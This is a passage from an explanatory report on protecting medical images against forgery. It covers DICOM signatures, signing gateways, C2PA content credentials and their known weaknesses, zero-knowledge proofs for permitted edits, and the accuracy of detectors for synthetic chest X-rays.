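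Even harmless processing can invalidate a signature. Some compressed formats store the pixel data in fragments, and software that regroups the fragments changes the bytes without changing the picture. Some DICOM files also omit the data type of each element, so a receiver may be unable to interpret a manufacturer's private fields and therefore unable to check a signature that covers them.

DICOM has a stricter set of rules for archives meant to preserve signatures. The archive must forward every value bit for bit, keep items in their original order and leave every element in place. These rules conflict with the routine correction of patient details.

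Someone also has to check the signatures, but DICOM's basic rules require this only "wherever possible". A signature that nobody checks on arrival may help an investigator later, but it won't stop a forged scan from reaching the model.

Some experts doubt that signing scans is worth the effort. In *Medical Image Integrity Issues*, Clunie, who edits the DICOM standard, lists hashes and signatures as "unusual, unnecessary, expensive" and notes that people usually consider reliable transport and storage sufficient. The absence of known attacks on stored scans supports this view, since hospitals have more urgent uses for their security budgets. But Mirsky and colleagues were able to read scans on a hospital's own network, so transport is not always reliable. Clunie also notes that many attacks come from insiders, and ordinary storage offers little protection against those with write access. Unlike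 Clunie, Levy and colleagues favor signatures, and would rely on them more than on defenses in the model.

### A signing gateway beside the scanner

Hospitals keep scanners for many years and can't easily add signing to them. Eichelberg and colleagues describe a proposal by Kroll and colleagues to place a very small computer between each scanner and the archive. This gateway signs each image before passing it on, so the scanner needs no new software.

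The gateway belongs right next to the scanner, preferably in a locked cabinet that also encloses the connecting cable. A gateway further along the cable than the device that Mirsky and colleagues hid would have signed whatever the device sent. The gateway's signature shows only that a file passed through it, so malware on the workstation remains a danger.

The main attraction of signing images at the scanner is probably that every scanner in a hospital could do it. The hospital could then require a signature on all of its own scans, so deleting the signature would no longer help an intruder. Scans from other hospitals would still need separate treatment.

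Signing images at a gateway beside the scanner protects them only if the software that reads them verifies the signatures. Adding that check is a large task for a hospital with hundreds of viewing stations. It's easier in an AI pipeline like the one in Pennsylvania, where all scans pass through one server and a single program could check them.

### Expired certificates and timestamps

A signature is reliable for only a few years, because its certificate expires and computers get better at breaking its cryptography. This is a problem when a model compares a new scan with one from six years ago, or when a court asks whether an old image is genuine, but it hardly matters when a model analyzes a scan minutes after the examination.

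Suppose a scanner's certificate is valid from 2026 to 2029, and a thief steals the secret key in 2030. The thief could forge a scan and date the signature 2027, because the signing software enters the date itself. Nobody could then tell the forgery from a real 2027 scan from the signatures alone.

A certified timestamp solves this problem. When the scanner signs a file, it sends the signature to an outside timestamping service, which adds the time, signs the result and returns it. The scanner's software then stores this timestamp in the file. The service never receives the image, so no patient data leaves the hospital. The real scan would have a timestamp from 2027, and the thief couldn't obtain one with that date in 2030. DICOM permits certified timestamps but does not require them.

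The timestamp's own signature also expires, so after some years the hospital may need a new timestamp for the old one. Eichelberg and colleagues say that signing every image again would be impractical in a large archive. They mention publishing the hashes on a blockchain as another option, since it would record the time without a trusted outside service. Clunie lists blockchain among the "purported panaceas" that hospitals should be wary of. For documents, ISO's *Digital signatures for healthcare documents* (2026) adapts established long-term signature formats, including those for PDF and XML files, to health care.

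### Outdated algorithms and draft Supplement 254

The June 2026 edition of DICOM still allows devices to sign with the old hash functions MD5, SHA-1 and RIPEMD-160. Its base profile also requires every verifier to accept them. Researchers have shown that MD5 and SHA-1 are open to collision attacks, in which an attacker constructs two different files with the same hash, gets the harmless one signed, and later replaces it with the other without invalidating the signature. This would be difficult with a scanner, because an attacker rarely controls exactly what the scanner records before it signs. The danger is greater with documents that the attacker writes.

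Zhang and colleagues drafted Supplement 254 to replace the old methods. It defines two sets of four profiles. Each set has a general profile and one for each of the three purposes in the table above. One set keeps RSA but limits new signatures to SHA-2 and SHA-3 hash functions, requires keys of at least 3,072 bits and adopts the current certificate format.

The other set uses elliptic curves, which achieve similar security with much shorter keys. A 256-bit elliptic-curve key is roughly as strong as a 3,072-bit RSA key. The draft recommends two signature methods, ECDSA and EdDSA, and five curves. It notes that China may require its own national algorithms. In the March 2026 version, the elliptic-curve profiles still call for the 1993 certificate format, even though one of the draft's aims is to move away from it.

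The most difficult issue is how to handle decades of old signatures. Zhang and colleagues considered requiring every product that follows the new profiles to verify old signatures but create only new ones. They instead proposed that the new profiles cover only the new algorithms, and that products claim support for old signatures separately. A hospital could then buy an AI tool that fully complies with the new profiles but can't verify a scan signed in 2015.

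A later summary in DICOM's committee news offers a partial solution by letting suppliers claim conformance for signing and verifying separately. A scanner could then create only new signatures, while an AI tool could accept both old and new ones. But the summary doesn't require suppliers to support the old ones, so hospitals would still have to ask whether they do. The draft also doesn't specify which signature methods to adopt against future quantum computers, because Zhang and colleagues consider the research unfinished.

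Supplement 254 is still a draft. According to the committee news, the working group will present and discuss it further before releasing it for public comment. A separate change proposal to deprecate the outdated algorithms in the existing profiles was already in the voting package for the November 2026 edition.

### Watermarks

Since anyone can delete a signature from the header, many researchers have tried hiding proof of authenticity in the image itself. A digital watermark is a faint pattern in the pixels that people hardly notice but software can detect. Fragile watermarks break when someone alters the image, so they are useful for detecting changes. Robust watermarks survive changes such as compression, so they can help identify where an image came from, but they may also survive the addition of a small forged nodule and so fail to reveal it.

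Eichelberg and colleagues see one real advantage in watermarks. They are much harder to remove than signatures, which would help in a hospital that handles both signed and unsigned scans. Eichelberg and colleagues also describe several serious drawbacks. A watermark degrades the image, which is usually unacceptable in medicine. Most designs therefore confine it to the background, but software can't reliably find the medically important region in every type of image.

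Watermarks could also confuse a model. If some training images carry a watermark and others don't, the model might learn to recognize the watermark instead of the disease. For example, if only the cancer clinic's scanner adds watermarks, a watermark would predict cancer. Watermarks are also faint artificial patterns, so a defender trying to keep such patterns away from a model has good reason not to add them.

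Another weakness of watermarks is that their security depends on a secret. If anyone can test for the watermark, an attacker can keep modifying the image until the test no longer finds it. If the test needs a secret key, the hospital has to give the key to every system that checks images and keep it from attackers. Digital signatures avoid this problem because the verifier needs only a public key. Medical watermarks also have no standard, so products from different suppliers can't read each other's watermarks. For a hospital today, signatures with a firm rule against unsigned in-house scans look like the better choice.

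### Encrypted transport protects only the journey

DICOM has included rules for sending images over TLS since 2000 and updated them in *Update BCP Secure Communications Profiles* (2022). TLS encrypts the data and detects changes made in transit. A gateway can add the encryption for devices that don't support TLS.

TLS protects data only until the receiving machine decrypts it. A chest CT may travel from the scanner to the archive over one TLS connection, and from the archive to the AI tool over another. In between, it is stored in the archive as an ordinary file. If an intruder adds a tumor to the scan there, the second connection will deliver the forged scan to the AI tool intact. Verifying a signature made by the scanner would reveal the change.

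Unlike signatures, TLS prevents an eavesdropper from reading the scan or capturing passwords in transit. If both machines have certificates, TLS also lets the archive refuse connections from unknown machines, which would protect many of the open servers that Yaben and colleagues found. Eichelberg and colleagues recommend using both TLS and signatures, so that a failure of one doesn't expose the whole system.

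For scans on disc, DICOM also has an encrypted file format that wraps the whole image and can include a signature on the wrapper. DICOM's network protocol can't carry such a file, so the receiving hospital has to decrypt it before sending it to the archive. The decrypted image no longer has the wrapper's signature, so only a signature inside its header can reveal later changes.

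## Content credentials, and proof of origin that survives editing

DICOM signatures can't help with a patient's photograph of a mole or a referral letter saved as a PDF. For files like these, a clinic or an insurer could check a content credential, which is a signed record of origin and edits attached to the file. Software can add to the record each time someone edits the file. This is useful for scans too, because hospitals have good reasons to change a scan after the scanner has signed it, and the change invalidates a plain signature.

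The Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), which technology and media companies founded in February 2021, publishes the standard for these credentials. Goldman (2025), in *Big Tech’s standard for fighting AI fakes puts privacy on the line*, lists Google, Adobe, Microsoft, Amazon, OpenAI and Meta among its backers. In October 2023, Leica's M11-P became the first consumer camera to attach credentials, according to *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026). C2PA reports that more than 6,000 members and affiliates now have live applications.

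### What a credential contains

C2PA's *Use of Content Credentials to identity synthetic and non-synthetic content* (2026), a guide to version 2.4 of the standard, describes the three parts of a manifest, which is commonly called a content credential. Assertions are statements about the file, such as which camera took the picture or what an editor did to it. The claim lists the assertions with a hash of each one, and the claim signature is a digital signature over the claim.

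One assertion, the hard binding, ties the manifest to the file by storing the file's hash. Every standard manifest must contain exactly one. If *H* is the hash function, *b* the stored hash, *a*₁ the assertion that holds it, *c* the claim and *s* the signature, the structure looks like this:

$$b = H(\text{file}), \qquad c = \big(H(a_1), \dots, H(a_k)\big), \qquad s = \text{Sign}(c)$$

If a forger changes one pixel, the file's hash no longer equals *b*. If the forger updates *b*, the assertion no longer matches its hash in the claim, and if the forger then updates the claim, the signature fails. The manifest usually sits inside the file, so the hash has to skip the bytes that hold the manifest.

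Every standard manifest must also list actions, starting with either "created" or "opened". For a generated image, the "created" action includes a source-type code that marks it as the output of a trained model.

The signer's certificate has to come from an authority on a trust list. Hospitals that use DICOM signatures choose their own trusted authorities, whereas C2PA maintains one list for everybody. A validator, the program that checks credentials, can rate a manifest as well-formed, valid or trusted. A manifest is rated "trusted" only if its signer's certificate traces back to the C2PA list.

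### How the record grows as people edit the file

Suppose Jane Doe photographs a mole with a phone that signs its pictures. The phone writes a manifest with the action "created" and the hash of the photograph. Jane then crops the picture in an editing app that supports the standard. The app checks the phone's manifest and writes a second one, with the actions "opened" and "cropped", a reference to the original photograph as the parent, and the hash of the cropped picture. The file now contains both manifests.

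An insurer can check only the newest manifest against the pixels, because the uncropped photograph is no longer in the file. For the phone's earlier manifest, it relies on the app's signed note that the manifest was valid when the app opened the picture. The record is therefore reliable only if every program that added to it wrote accurate entries.

The record can also have gaps. If Jane crops the photograph in an old program and then opens it in one that supports credentials, nothing in the file records the crop. C2PA holds that whoever signs the new manifest also implicitly vouches for the crop.

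### What a valid credential leaves open

A trusted credential shows that the protected parts of the file have not changed since a listed signer signed it. According to C2PA (2025), it does not show whether the recorded information is true. A phone will sign a photograph of a printed forgery, and the credential on Jane's picture doesn't establish whose mole was photographed. The insurance fraud that Finlayson and colleagues imagined, which uses photographs of other patients' moles, would therefore still work.

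Some parts of the file may be unprotected. Golaszewski, Krawetz and colleagues (2026), in *Verifying Provenance of Digital Media*, examined versions 2.2 to 2.4 of the standard and several products. The standard lets a camera leave some bytes out of the hash so that a user can remove private details later. Google's Pixel 10 Pro leaves out the location. The researchers replaced the location in a signed photograph, and a validator displayed the false location without a warning.

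They also found that an attacker can replace the trusted timestamp, because the signed data doesn't refer to it. An honest timestamping service gives only the current time, so the most likely abuse is making an old picture look recent, as a claimant with an old injury might want to do.

Credentials can also expire. An image from a pilot program run by Arizona's Secretary of State passed validation in January 2025 and failed a year later, although the file had not changed. C2PA's remedy is a timestamp, as with DICOM signatures, along with proof that the certificate was in force.

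A picture's credential and watermark can also contradict each other. In *Authenticated Contradictions from Desynchronized Provenance and Watermarking*, Nemecek, He and colleagues (2026) produced files with a valid manifest asserting human authorship and an AI generator's watermark in the pixels. Both checks pass because neither uses the other's result. An insurer that runs both needs a rule for conflicts, and sending such files to a person seems safest.

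Golaszewski and colleagues conclude that nobody should yet rely on C2PA for high-stakes uses such as legal evidence. C2PA version 2.3 and the Pixel 10 Pro incorporate some of their suggestions, but version 2.4 addresses none of their remaining concerns.

### The Nikon Z6 III

In August 2025 Nikon added content credentials to its Z6 III camera, mainly for media organizations and creators whose work depends on trust. Within weeks Adam Horshack, a contributor to the website Nikon Rumors, got the camera to sign a picture it had not taken.

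The Nikon Z6 III's multiple-exposure mode can overlay a new exposure on a picture already on the memory card. Horshack used it to combine a picture from a camera that couldn't sign with a black frame taken with the lens cap on. The Z6 III signed the result as a photograph it had taken. The signed image passed the online check of the Content Authenticity Initiative, a group that Adobe founded, according to PetaPixel's *Nikon Z6 III’s C2PA Functionality Has a Significant Security Vulnerability* (2025).

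Nikon confirmed the problem and suspended its Authenticity Service, according to a notice in Nikon Rumors' *Nikon temporarily suspended the Nikon Authenticity Service* (2025). Horshack then obtained a valid signature for a wholly AI-generated image of a pug flying a plane. PetaPixel's *Nikon Can’t Fully Solve the Z6 III’s C2PA Problems Alone* (2025) explains that the suspension only stopped photographers from installing new certificates. Digital Camera World's *Nikon revokes all C2PA image authenticity certificates after major vulnerability exposed* reports that Nikon next announced it would revoke every certificate it had issued.

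After the revocation in November 2025, Golaszewski and colleagues checked an AI image that Horshack's method had signed. One of Adobe's tools still reported the signature as valid, another validator reported it as invalid, and neither reported the revocation. The standard makes checking for revoked certificates optional because an online query can reveal which file someone is looking at. It also forbids downloading a list of revoked certificates instead, even though Golaszewski and colleagues consider this better for privacy.

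Even a strict check would have trouble with the Nikon case. C2PA designed credentials to stay valid after a revocation if a timestamp shows that the signature came first. This works if someone steals a key on a known date. But the Nikon flaw was there from the start, so a timestamp from September 2025 can't separate a real photograph from a forgery, and a validator has to accept both or reject both.

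The camera signed any image its software supplied, so nobody had to break the cryptography. A CT workstation could have the same weakness if it imports outside images and signs everything it stores. A hospital buying a scanner that signs images should ask which ones it will sign, and have someone try to get it to sign an image it didn't produce.

One of C2PA's main drafters told the World Privacy Forum, a nonprofit that studies data privacy, that most of the demonstrated forgeries reflected faulty implementations rather than flaws in the standard, and that some may have been based on old versions. C2PA runs a conformance program that assesses products and records a security level in each signer's certificate. Golaszewski and colleagues object that the program relies largely on what companies report about themselves and doesn't examine source code. This matters more for a hospital, which can't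 inspect the code itself and would rely on the certificate.

### How often credentials survive

Most credentials are probably lost when files are shared. Social media platforms resize and recompress pictures on upload, and the new file usually lacks the manifest. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* lists screenshots, re-encoding and "most upload paths" as ways to lose it. A missing credential is therefore poor evidence of tampering.

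There seems to be no published measurement of the share of credentials that survive an upload. The available figures describe related things:

- The International Press Telecommunications Council (IPTC), which sets metadata standards for news, checks pictures on websites for manifests. By July 2026 it had found 15 in 6,845 images, or 0.22%, according to IPTC's *C2PA content credentials*. Four of the 15 were on the council's own site.
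- Of those 15 manifests, 13 were valid. One certificate had expired, and in one case the picture had changed after signing, which usually happens when a delivery network recompresses it.
- Indicator, a publication on digital deception, posted 516 AI-generated images and videos on five platforms in 2025. The platforms correctly labeled 169 of them, about a third. Pinterest did best, with 55%.

Most of the pictures counted in the first figure probably never had a credential, so the low share doesn't show how many credentials were lost. Missing labels in Indicator's audit also don't prove that platforms deleted the credentials. Andy Parsons of Adobe, a leading figure in C2PA, told Indicator that many platforms read the data without displaying it.

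When Indicator repeated the audit in March 2026, LinkedIn, Pinterest and YouTube correctly labeled everything from OpenAI's models, IPTC reports. Pinterest still missed Google's credentials, which use a different version of the standard, and Instagram seemed to read another type of metadata and ignore C2PA. A hospital portal could have the same problem with pictures from different makes of phone.

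C2PA addresses stripping with durable credentials. The signer stores a copy of the manifest in an online repository and makes it findable through an invisible watermark or a fingerprint. The watermark holds an identifier for the manifest. The fingerprint is a rough description of the picture, computed by software, that stays much the same after resizing. Unlike a hash, a fingerprint can match a picture that is merely similar, so C2PA recommends that a person review the result.

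Like a robust watermark, a fingerprint would probably survive the addition of a small forged nodule. For medical images, it would therefore be more useful for finding an original to compare than for proving that a scan is unaltered. The repository would also hold records about patients, so it would have to be inside the hospital or under equally strict control.

### Article 50 of the EU AI Act

Content credentials let cameras attach proof of origin to real pictures. Article 50 of the European Union's AI Act also addresses synthetic content. It requires providers of systems that generate synthetic audio, images, video or text to mark the output in a machine-readable format, so that software can detect that it is artificial. The marking must be effective, interoperable, robust and reliable as far as technically feasible. The duty doesn't apply where a system only assists with standard editing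 or doesn't substantially alter what the user put in. With some exceptions, anyone who uses AI to make a deepfake must disclose that the content is artificial.

The Act, as adopted in 2024, applies these duties from 2 August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed more time for generators already on the market, so the marking deadline for those generators depends on how lawmakers amended the Act.

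Article 50 doesn't prescribe C2PA, though a signed manifest is one way to supply the mark. The law gives radiology departments only limited protection. Checking for a mark takes little effort and may catch a careless fraudster who submits a generated X-ray with the mark still in the file. But a more careful fraudster will take a screenshot or use private software that never adds a mark. Mirsky and colleagues trained their own forgery tool, and a criminal who did the same would be unlikely to comply with a labeling rule. A mark is therefore good evidence that an image is synthetic, but a department can't infer from a missing mark that an image is real.

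### The privacy objections

In *Privacy, Identity and Trust in C2PA* (World Privacy Forum, September 2025), Kate Kaye and Pam Dixon object to how much a credential can reveal. It may contain the time and place of a photograph, the device, the edits and, through extensions, a link to a person's verified identity. Other systems can collect and combine these details. The credential on a patient's photograph of a mole could include the coordinates of the patient's home.

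Under C2PA's specifications, users should be able to choose what a credential contains, and the core standard leaves out people's identities. Kaye and Dixon reply that companies building the products may not follow this guidance. C2PA concedes in its own analysis of possible harms that a product might add sensitive information automatically.

Credentials also allow redaction, which removes an assertion from an earlier manifest. Docs.rs' *c2pa 0.83.0*, the documentation of an open-source library, includes an example that removes GPS coordinates before someone shares a picture. But the list of edits can't be redacted. A new manifest also has to record any redaction, and the label of the removed assertion normally stays visible. In a hospital, a label naming a cancer trial could reveal a diagnosis even after the assertion's contents were removed.

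Kaye and Dixon also worry that if trusted pictures become the norm, an independent journalist whose certificate isn't on the list may look dishonest. C2PA answers that it doesn't intend to create two classes of media, that anyone may use the standard free of charge, and that nobody should judge a file only by whether it has a credential. The criteria for joining the list were not public when Kaye and Dixon finished their research in mid-2025, but C2PA has since opened its conformance program and published the requirements. The program may help small software companies more than individuals, who still need a certificate from a listed authority.

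Content credentials still raise privacy concerns. *Trustworthy by Design*, a study published in July 2026 by the human rights organization WITNESS, examines seven scenarios in which credentials could enable identity disclosure, profiling or surveillance. A clinic that accepts patients' photographs can avoid most of these risks by checking the credential on arrival, recording the result and deleting the details it doesn't need. It should also avoid treating patients with older phones as suspects.

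### Credentials in hospitals

C2PA developed around news and social media. Its explainer describes seven uses, which concern consumers, journalism, publishing, online platforms, investigators, evidence of police violence and retouched advertising. The World Privacy Forum sorted early products into categories that include cameras, search engines and business documents but not medical imaging. Neither source documents a hospital using content credentials with DICOM files. Someone may have tried it, but a hospital that wanted to start now would probably have to do much of the design itself.

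Content credentials could technically be attached to DICOM scans. If a file format can't hold a manifest, the standard allows it to be stored in a separate file, called a sidecar. Organizations can also define their own assertions, so a hospital could add one for the slice position or the intercept. But the sidecar would have to follow the scan through an archive and a network protocol built for DICOM files, and software that ignored it would leave it behind. DICOM files can already hold signatures, so credentials would add little at the scanner. They look more useful at later stages, where software legitimately changes the image.

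### Legitimate changes that break a signature

De-identifying, resizing or compressing an image breaks the scanner's signature, and the failed check alone doesn't show whether someone removed a name or added a tumor.

One solution is a trusted gateway that verifies the scanner's signature, makes the permitted changes and signs the result with its own key. The AI company then checks only the gateway's signature. This handles any edit and needs no new cryptography, but the company has to trust the gateway completely.

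A second approach is to have the scanner sign the pixels and technical fields separately from the patient's details. De-identification software would delete the signature on the patient's details along with the name, and leave the other signature intact. Because this software often replaces the image and study identifiers that DICOM's creator profile covers, the hospital would need an additional signature outside that profile.

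A more flexible version hashes every field separately and signs the list of hashes. The software can then delete a name but leave its hash in place, and the signature is still valid. The software has to hash the name together with a long random number and delete that number along with the name. Otherwise anyone could hash a list of common names and see which one matched.

Signatures over selected fields fail as soon as the pixels change. *JPEGs Just Got Snipped* (2025) presents a signature that stays valid when a JPEG image is cropped, but not when it is scaled, recompressed or blurred. This signature might suit a model that reads only a small region around a nodule, but it wouldn't help one that reads a shrunken copy of the whole X-ray.

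C2PA uses linked manifests to keep a history instead of one signature. The hospital's software would write a new manifest for the edited scan, name the original as its parent and redact assertions that identify the patient. The company could then see what the scanner signed and which edits followed, which a gateway signature alone wouldn't show. But the company doesn't have the original scan, so it can't check the first manifest against it and still has to rely on the software that made the edits.

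The history can also leak information. In the example in C2PA's *Content Credentials*, the camera's manifest contains a thumbnail of the picture. If an X-ray has the patient's name printed in a corner, the thumbnail may still show it after the software has blacked it out in the full image, so the thumbnail would have to be redacted too.

### Proving that an edit was permitted

The remaining approach removes the need to trust the editing software. A zero-knowledge proof lets someone show that a statement is true without revealing the data behind it. *ZK-IMG* (2022) applies this to photographs, for example when a newspaper wants to blur the faces of bystanders without publishing the original. The newspaper publishes the edited picture *y*, the original's hash *h* and the camera's signature on that hash. It then proves that it knows a hidden original *x* for which both of these equations hold:

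$$H(x) = h \qquad \text{and} \qquad f(x) = y$$

The function *f* is the permitted edit. The first equation ties the hidden picture to the camera's signature, and the second shows that the edit was the only change. A reader can check the proof without seeing the faces.

Researchers have built several such systems. *JPEGs Just Got Snipped* compares three of them:

- PhotoProof, by Naveh and Tromer, accepts any set of permitted edits that its designer chooses.
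- ZK-IMG, by Kang and colleagues, keeps the original private but is slower and produces larger proofs than croppable signatures.
- VerITAS, by Datta and colleagues, can handle large images but needs a lot of computing power and bandwidth.

Researchers with a competing method made the comparison, but it fits how these proofs work. The prover has to turn the whole calculation, including the hash, into a very long list of equations.

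Proofs about metadata take much less computation than proofs about edited pixels, because a location consists of only a few numbers and an X-ray of several million. *Soft Redaction of Image Provenance via Zero-Knowledge Proofs* (Awan and Collomosse, 2026) describes a way to hide a photograph's location and prove only that it lies within some distance of a public landmark. Software can make such a location proof in seconds and check it in milliseconds, and the method works with C2PA. A similar proof might show that a scan dates from the right month without giving the day.

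### One chest X-ray, two routes

Suppose a scanner produces a chest X-ray of 2,048 × 2,048 pixels and signs the whole file. The name Jane Doe appears in the file's header and in the top left corner of the picture. An outside company's model requires an anonymous image of 1,024 × 1,024 pixels, so the hospital's software replaces the name in the header with a pseudonym, blacks out the corner, and averages each 2 × 2 block of pixels into one. For example, a block with the values 1000, 1004, 1010 and 1006 becomes one pixel with the value 1005. After these changes, the scanner's signature no longer matches the file.

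On the first route, a gateway makes these changes. It first checks the scanner's signature. If an intruder has added a nodule to the scan in the archive, the check fails and the gateway rejects the scan. If the check passes, the gateway edits the image, signs it and sends it to the company. The company then verifies the gateway's signature, which would also reveal any change made in transit. These steps probably take less time than running the model.

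If the intruder controls the gateway and changes the 1005 to 1105 as part of a forged nodule, the gateway signs the forgery and the company accepts it. The hospital can still catch this later because it keeps the original. A second machine with separate passwords could repeat the edits on a random sample of scans and compare the results. If the software always produces the same output from the same input, any difference is worth investigating.

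On the second route, the same software sends a zero-knowledge proof with the small image. For the block above, the proof must show that four times the new value equals the sum of the old ones, allowing for rounding. The correct value, 1005, gives the required sum of 4020. The forged value, 1105, gives 4420, so an intruder on the editing machine can't produce a valid proof for it. The company needs to trust only the scanner's key and the proof system.

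The averaging requires about a million such equations, and the hash probably requires more work. SHA-256 processes a file in 64-byte blocks, so this 8.4-megabyte image has about 131,000 of them, and the proof has to reproduce thousands of small operations for each one. A chest CT with hundreds of slices multiplies the work again. A hospital that needs a result within minutes would have to test the delay on its own images before choosing this method.

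The proof's value also depends on which edits the rule permits. If the rule allows a black box anywhere, an intruder can cover a tumor and prove that the edit was allowed. The rule should allow the box only in the corner where the scanner prints the patient's name.

| Route | Survives changes to the header | Survives resizing and lossy compression | What the AI company has to trust |
|---|---|---|---|
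| Trusted gateway | Yes | Yes | The gateway's software and key |
| Signature over selected fields | Yes, if designed for it | No | The scanner's key |
| Linked manifests with redaction | Yes | Yes, with a new manifest | Every program that added a manifest |
| Zero-knowledge proof | Yes, if the proof covers the change | Yes, if the proof covers the edit | The scanner's key, the proof system and the rule for permitted edits |

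The gateway is the practical choice today for a hospital that sends its own scans to a model. The hospital already has to trust its de-identification software with patients' names, and comparing random samples of the output with the original scans reduces the risk of trusting it with the pixels as well.

An insurer that receives a scan from a claimant, however, can't trust a gateway that the claimant controls. A zero-knowledge proof would solve this problem if the scanner had signed the original. Few scanners sign their images, so the insurer will usually do better to ask the hospital to send the scan directly.

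## Screening images that arrive without proof of origin

For years to come, most images will reach hospitals, insurers and research archives without a signature or content credential. Recipients can still use software to compare an image's pixels with those of known real and generated images and estimate which group it resembles, but the software can't establish that the image came from a scan of a particular patient.

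### What detectors look for

Image generators tend to leave faint statistical traces. In *CTForensics*, Li, Tan and colleagues (2026) separated CT slices into coarse and fine patterns. In real slices, the signal was mostly coarse and fell off smoothly toward the finest detail. Generated slices had streaks and uneven amounts of fine detail, which varied by generator.

Li and colleagues trained a detector on slices from one generator and tested it on slices from ten. Its accuracy averaged 96%, and realistic image processing lowered that by only about one point. However, the genuine slices for both training and testing came from a single collection. The test therefore shows that the detector can handle new generators, but not how well it would recognize genuine scans from an unfamiliar hospital.

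### An intake test for chest X-rays

*From Augmentation to Synthetic Evidence* (Shahriyar, Sehili and colleagues, October 2026) tested how well a research archive could screen the chest X-rays that people submit to it. A generated X-ray can be useful for training a model if the submitter declares it, but it is misleading if the submitter presents it as a record of a patient's examination. Because the pixels are identical in both cases, the team asked separately whether the image is good enough to use, whether it looks generated, and whether an independent record supports the claim that an examination took place.

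For the quality check, the team used MedGemma 1.5, Google's vision-language model for medicine. An X-ray passed if MedGemma classified it as a usable chest X-ray, rated its visibility at least 3 out of 4, and rated its artifacts no worse than 1 out of 4. About 75% of the genuine X-rays passed. The rate was 83% for those taken from back to front, the usual view for patients who can stand, but 47.5% for the front-to-back views typical of portable machines. An archive that relied on this check would reject many X-rays of patients too ill to leave their beds.

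The origin classifier starts with DINOv3, a general-purpose vision model from Meta that converts each image into a list of numbers. A simple statistical model then weighs these numbers to produce a score, which is higher when the image looks more synthetic. The team trained the statistical model on 1,500 genuine X-rays from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) and 1,500 attributed to a generator called Cheff. They tested it on other images from both sources and on SynthCheX, a public collection made with a generator that was not used in the training data.

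The team still needed a threshold above which a score counts as suspicious. They scored another 3,000 genuine NIH X-rays and compared each new image *x* with them:

$$p(x) = \frac{1 + \text{number of the 3,000 scores at least as high as } s(x)}{3{,}001}$$

Here *s*(*x*) is the new image's score. The classifier flags the image if *p* is 0.05 or less, which happens when no more than 149 of the 3,000 genuine X-rays score at least as high. This keeps the expected false-alarm rate at or below 5%, as long as new genuine images come from the same population as the 3,000. The value *p* measures how unusual the score would be for a genuine NIH X-ray, not the probability that the image is genuine.

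On the test images, the classifier flagged 110 of 2,297 genuine X-rays, or 4.8%. It rejected all 1,000 Cheff images and 4,677 of 5,000 SynthCheX images, or 93.5%. Of the 323 SynthCheX images it missed, 152 also passed the quality check. Together, the two checks rejected 662 genuine X-rays, more than a quarter of the total, 580 of which failed the quality check.

Shahriyar and colleagues also simulated a submitter who picks the most convincing fakes. Qwen, another vision-language model, chose the 20 best-looking images from 1,000 SynthCheX candidates. Of these, 17 passed the quality check, compared with 8 of 20 images chosen at random. But only one passed both checks, compared with two of the random images. A convincing appearance doesn't seem to hide the traces that the classifier uses, though samples of 20 are too small to rule out a modest advantage.

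This submitter never saw the classifier's scores. Someone who could test images against the classifier could discard the ones it flagged and submit the rest, so an archive shouldn't report scores to submitters or allow unlimited attempts.

### JPEG compression and a change of hospital

JPEG compression discards fine detail, including many of the traces, and adds patterns of its own. The table shows the team's results after compressing 1,000 genuine and 1,000 SynthCheX images at quality 75, an ordinary setting.

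| Images and classifier | Genuine images flagged | SynthCheX images rejected |
|---|---|---|
| No added compression, original threshold | 45 of 1,000 | 954 of 1,000 |
| JPEG, original threshold | 820 of 1,000 | 987 of 1,000 |
| JPEG, threshold recalibrated on compressed images | 65 of 1,000 | 486 of 1,000 |
| JPEG, classifier trained on processed images and recalibrated | 41 of 1,000 | 906 of 1,000 |

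The detection rate in the second row is high because the classifier flagged almost everything. Compression had raised the scores of genuine and generated images alike. Recalibrating the threshold brought the false alarms back down, but the classifier then missed more than half of the fakes because compression had also made the two groups more alike. The chance that a random fake scores higher than a random genuine image fell from 98.7% to 84.1%, where 50% would be guessing.

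Training on compressed and resized copies recovered most of the loss. The last row still applies only if the archive knows how each image was compressed and can choose the matching threshold. When the team used one threshold for a mixture of processing types, the improved classifier flagged 614 of 1,000 genuine images compressed at quality 50.

Detectors for everyday pictures also become less accurate when images are compressed or otherwise degraded. *Degradation-Consistent Paired Training for Robust AI-Generated Image Detection* (2026) reports that heavy JPEG compression reduced one classifier's accuracy from 86.2% to 52.3%. In *Déjà VAE* (2026), trained detectors scored 19 to 27 points lower after images were resized and saved again as JPEGs, or slightly blurred. People routinely make these changes to genuine images, so a poor result after compression is weak evidence of anyone's intentions.

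Images from a different hospital caused even more trouble. Shahriyar and colleagues ran their original classifier, with its NIH threshold, on 957 genuine chest X-rays from Indiana University. It wrongly flagged 568 (59.4%). The version trained on processed images still flagged 493, and a classifier built on MedGemma's image software flagged 152. A crude classifier using six simple measurements, such as average brightness, flagged only 27, but it had caught barely more than half of the SynthCheX images.

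Before using such a classifier, a hospital should therefore calibrate it on genuine scans from its own machines. That would help with other scans from those machines, but the images that most need screening come from other hospitals, whose scanners and software may be unfamiliar.

### When fakes are rare

A false-alarm rate of 4.8% is high when nearly all images are genuine. Nobody knows how many incoming scans are fake, but suppose 10 out of 10,000 are. At a detection rate of 93.5%, the classifier catches about 9 of them. It also flags 4.8% of the 9,990 genuine images, or about 480, so only about one flagged image in 52 is fake.

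In general, if a share *π* of all images is fake, *d* is the detection rate and *f* is the false-alarm rate, the share of flagged images that are fake is:

$$\frac{\pi d}{\pi d + (1-\pi) f}$$

At the 59.4% false-alarm rate from the Indiana test, the classifier still catches about 9 fakes but raises about 5,930 false alarms, so only about one flagged image in 640 is fake. This assumes that the detection rate stays at 93.5%, which the test couldn't measure because it included no fakes.

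A stricter threshold helps. Shahriyar and colleagues also tried one designed for a 1% false-alarm rate. It caught 86.8% of the SynthCheX images and flagged 1.1% of the genuine NIH ones. Among the same 10,000 images, it would catch about 9 fakes and raise 113 false alarms, so about one in 14 flagged images would be fake. For half of the flagged images to be fake, the false-alarm rate would have to be about 0.1%. A hospital would have to test the classifier on thousands of genuine scans to confirm a rate that low.

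Laboratory tests often use equal numbers of real and fake images, which makes a classifier's flags look much more trustworthy. If 5,000 of the 10,000 images were fake, the same classifier would flag 4,675 of them along with 240 real images, so 95% of the flagged images would be fake. An insurer could therefore learn more from a flag on a claim that already looks suspicious than from a flag on a routine scan.

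### Detectors built for medical forgeries

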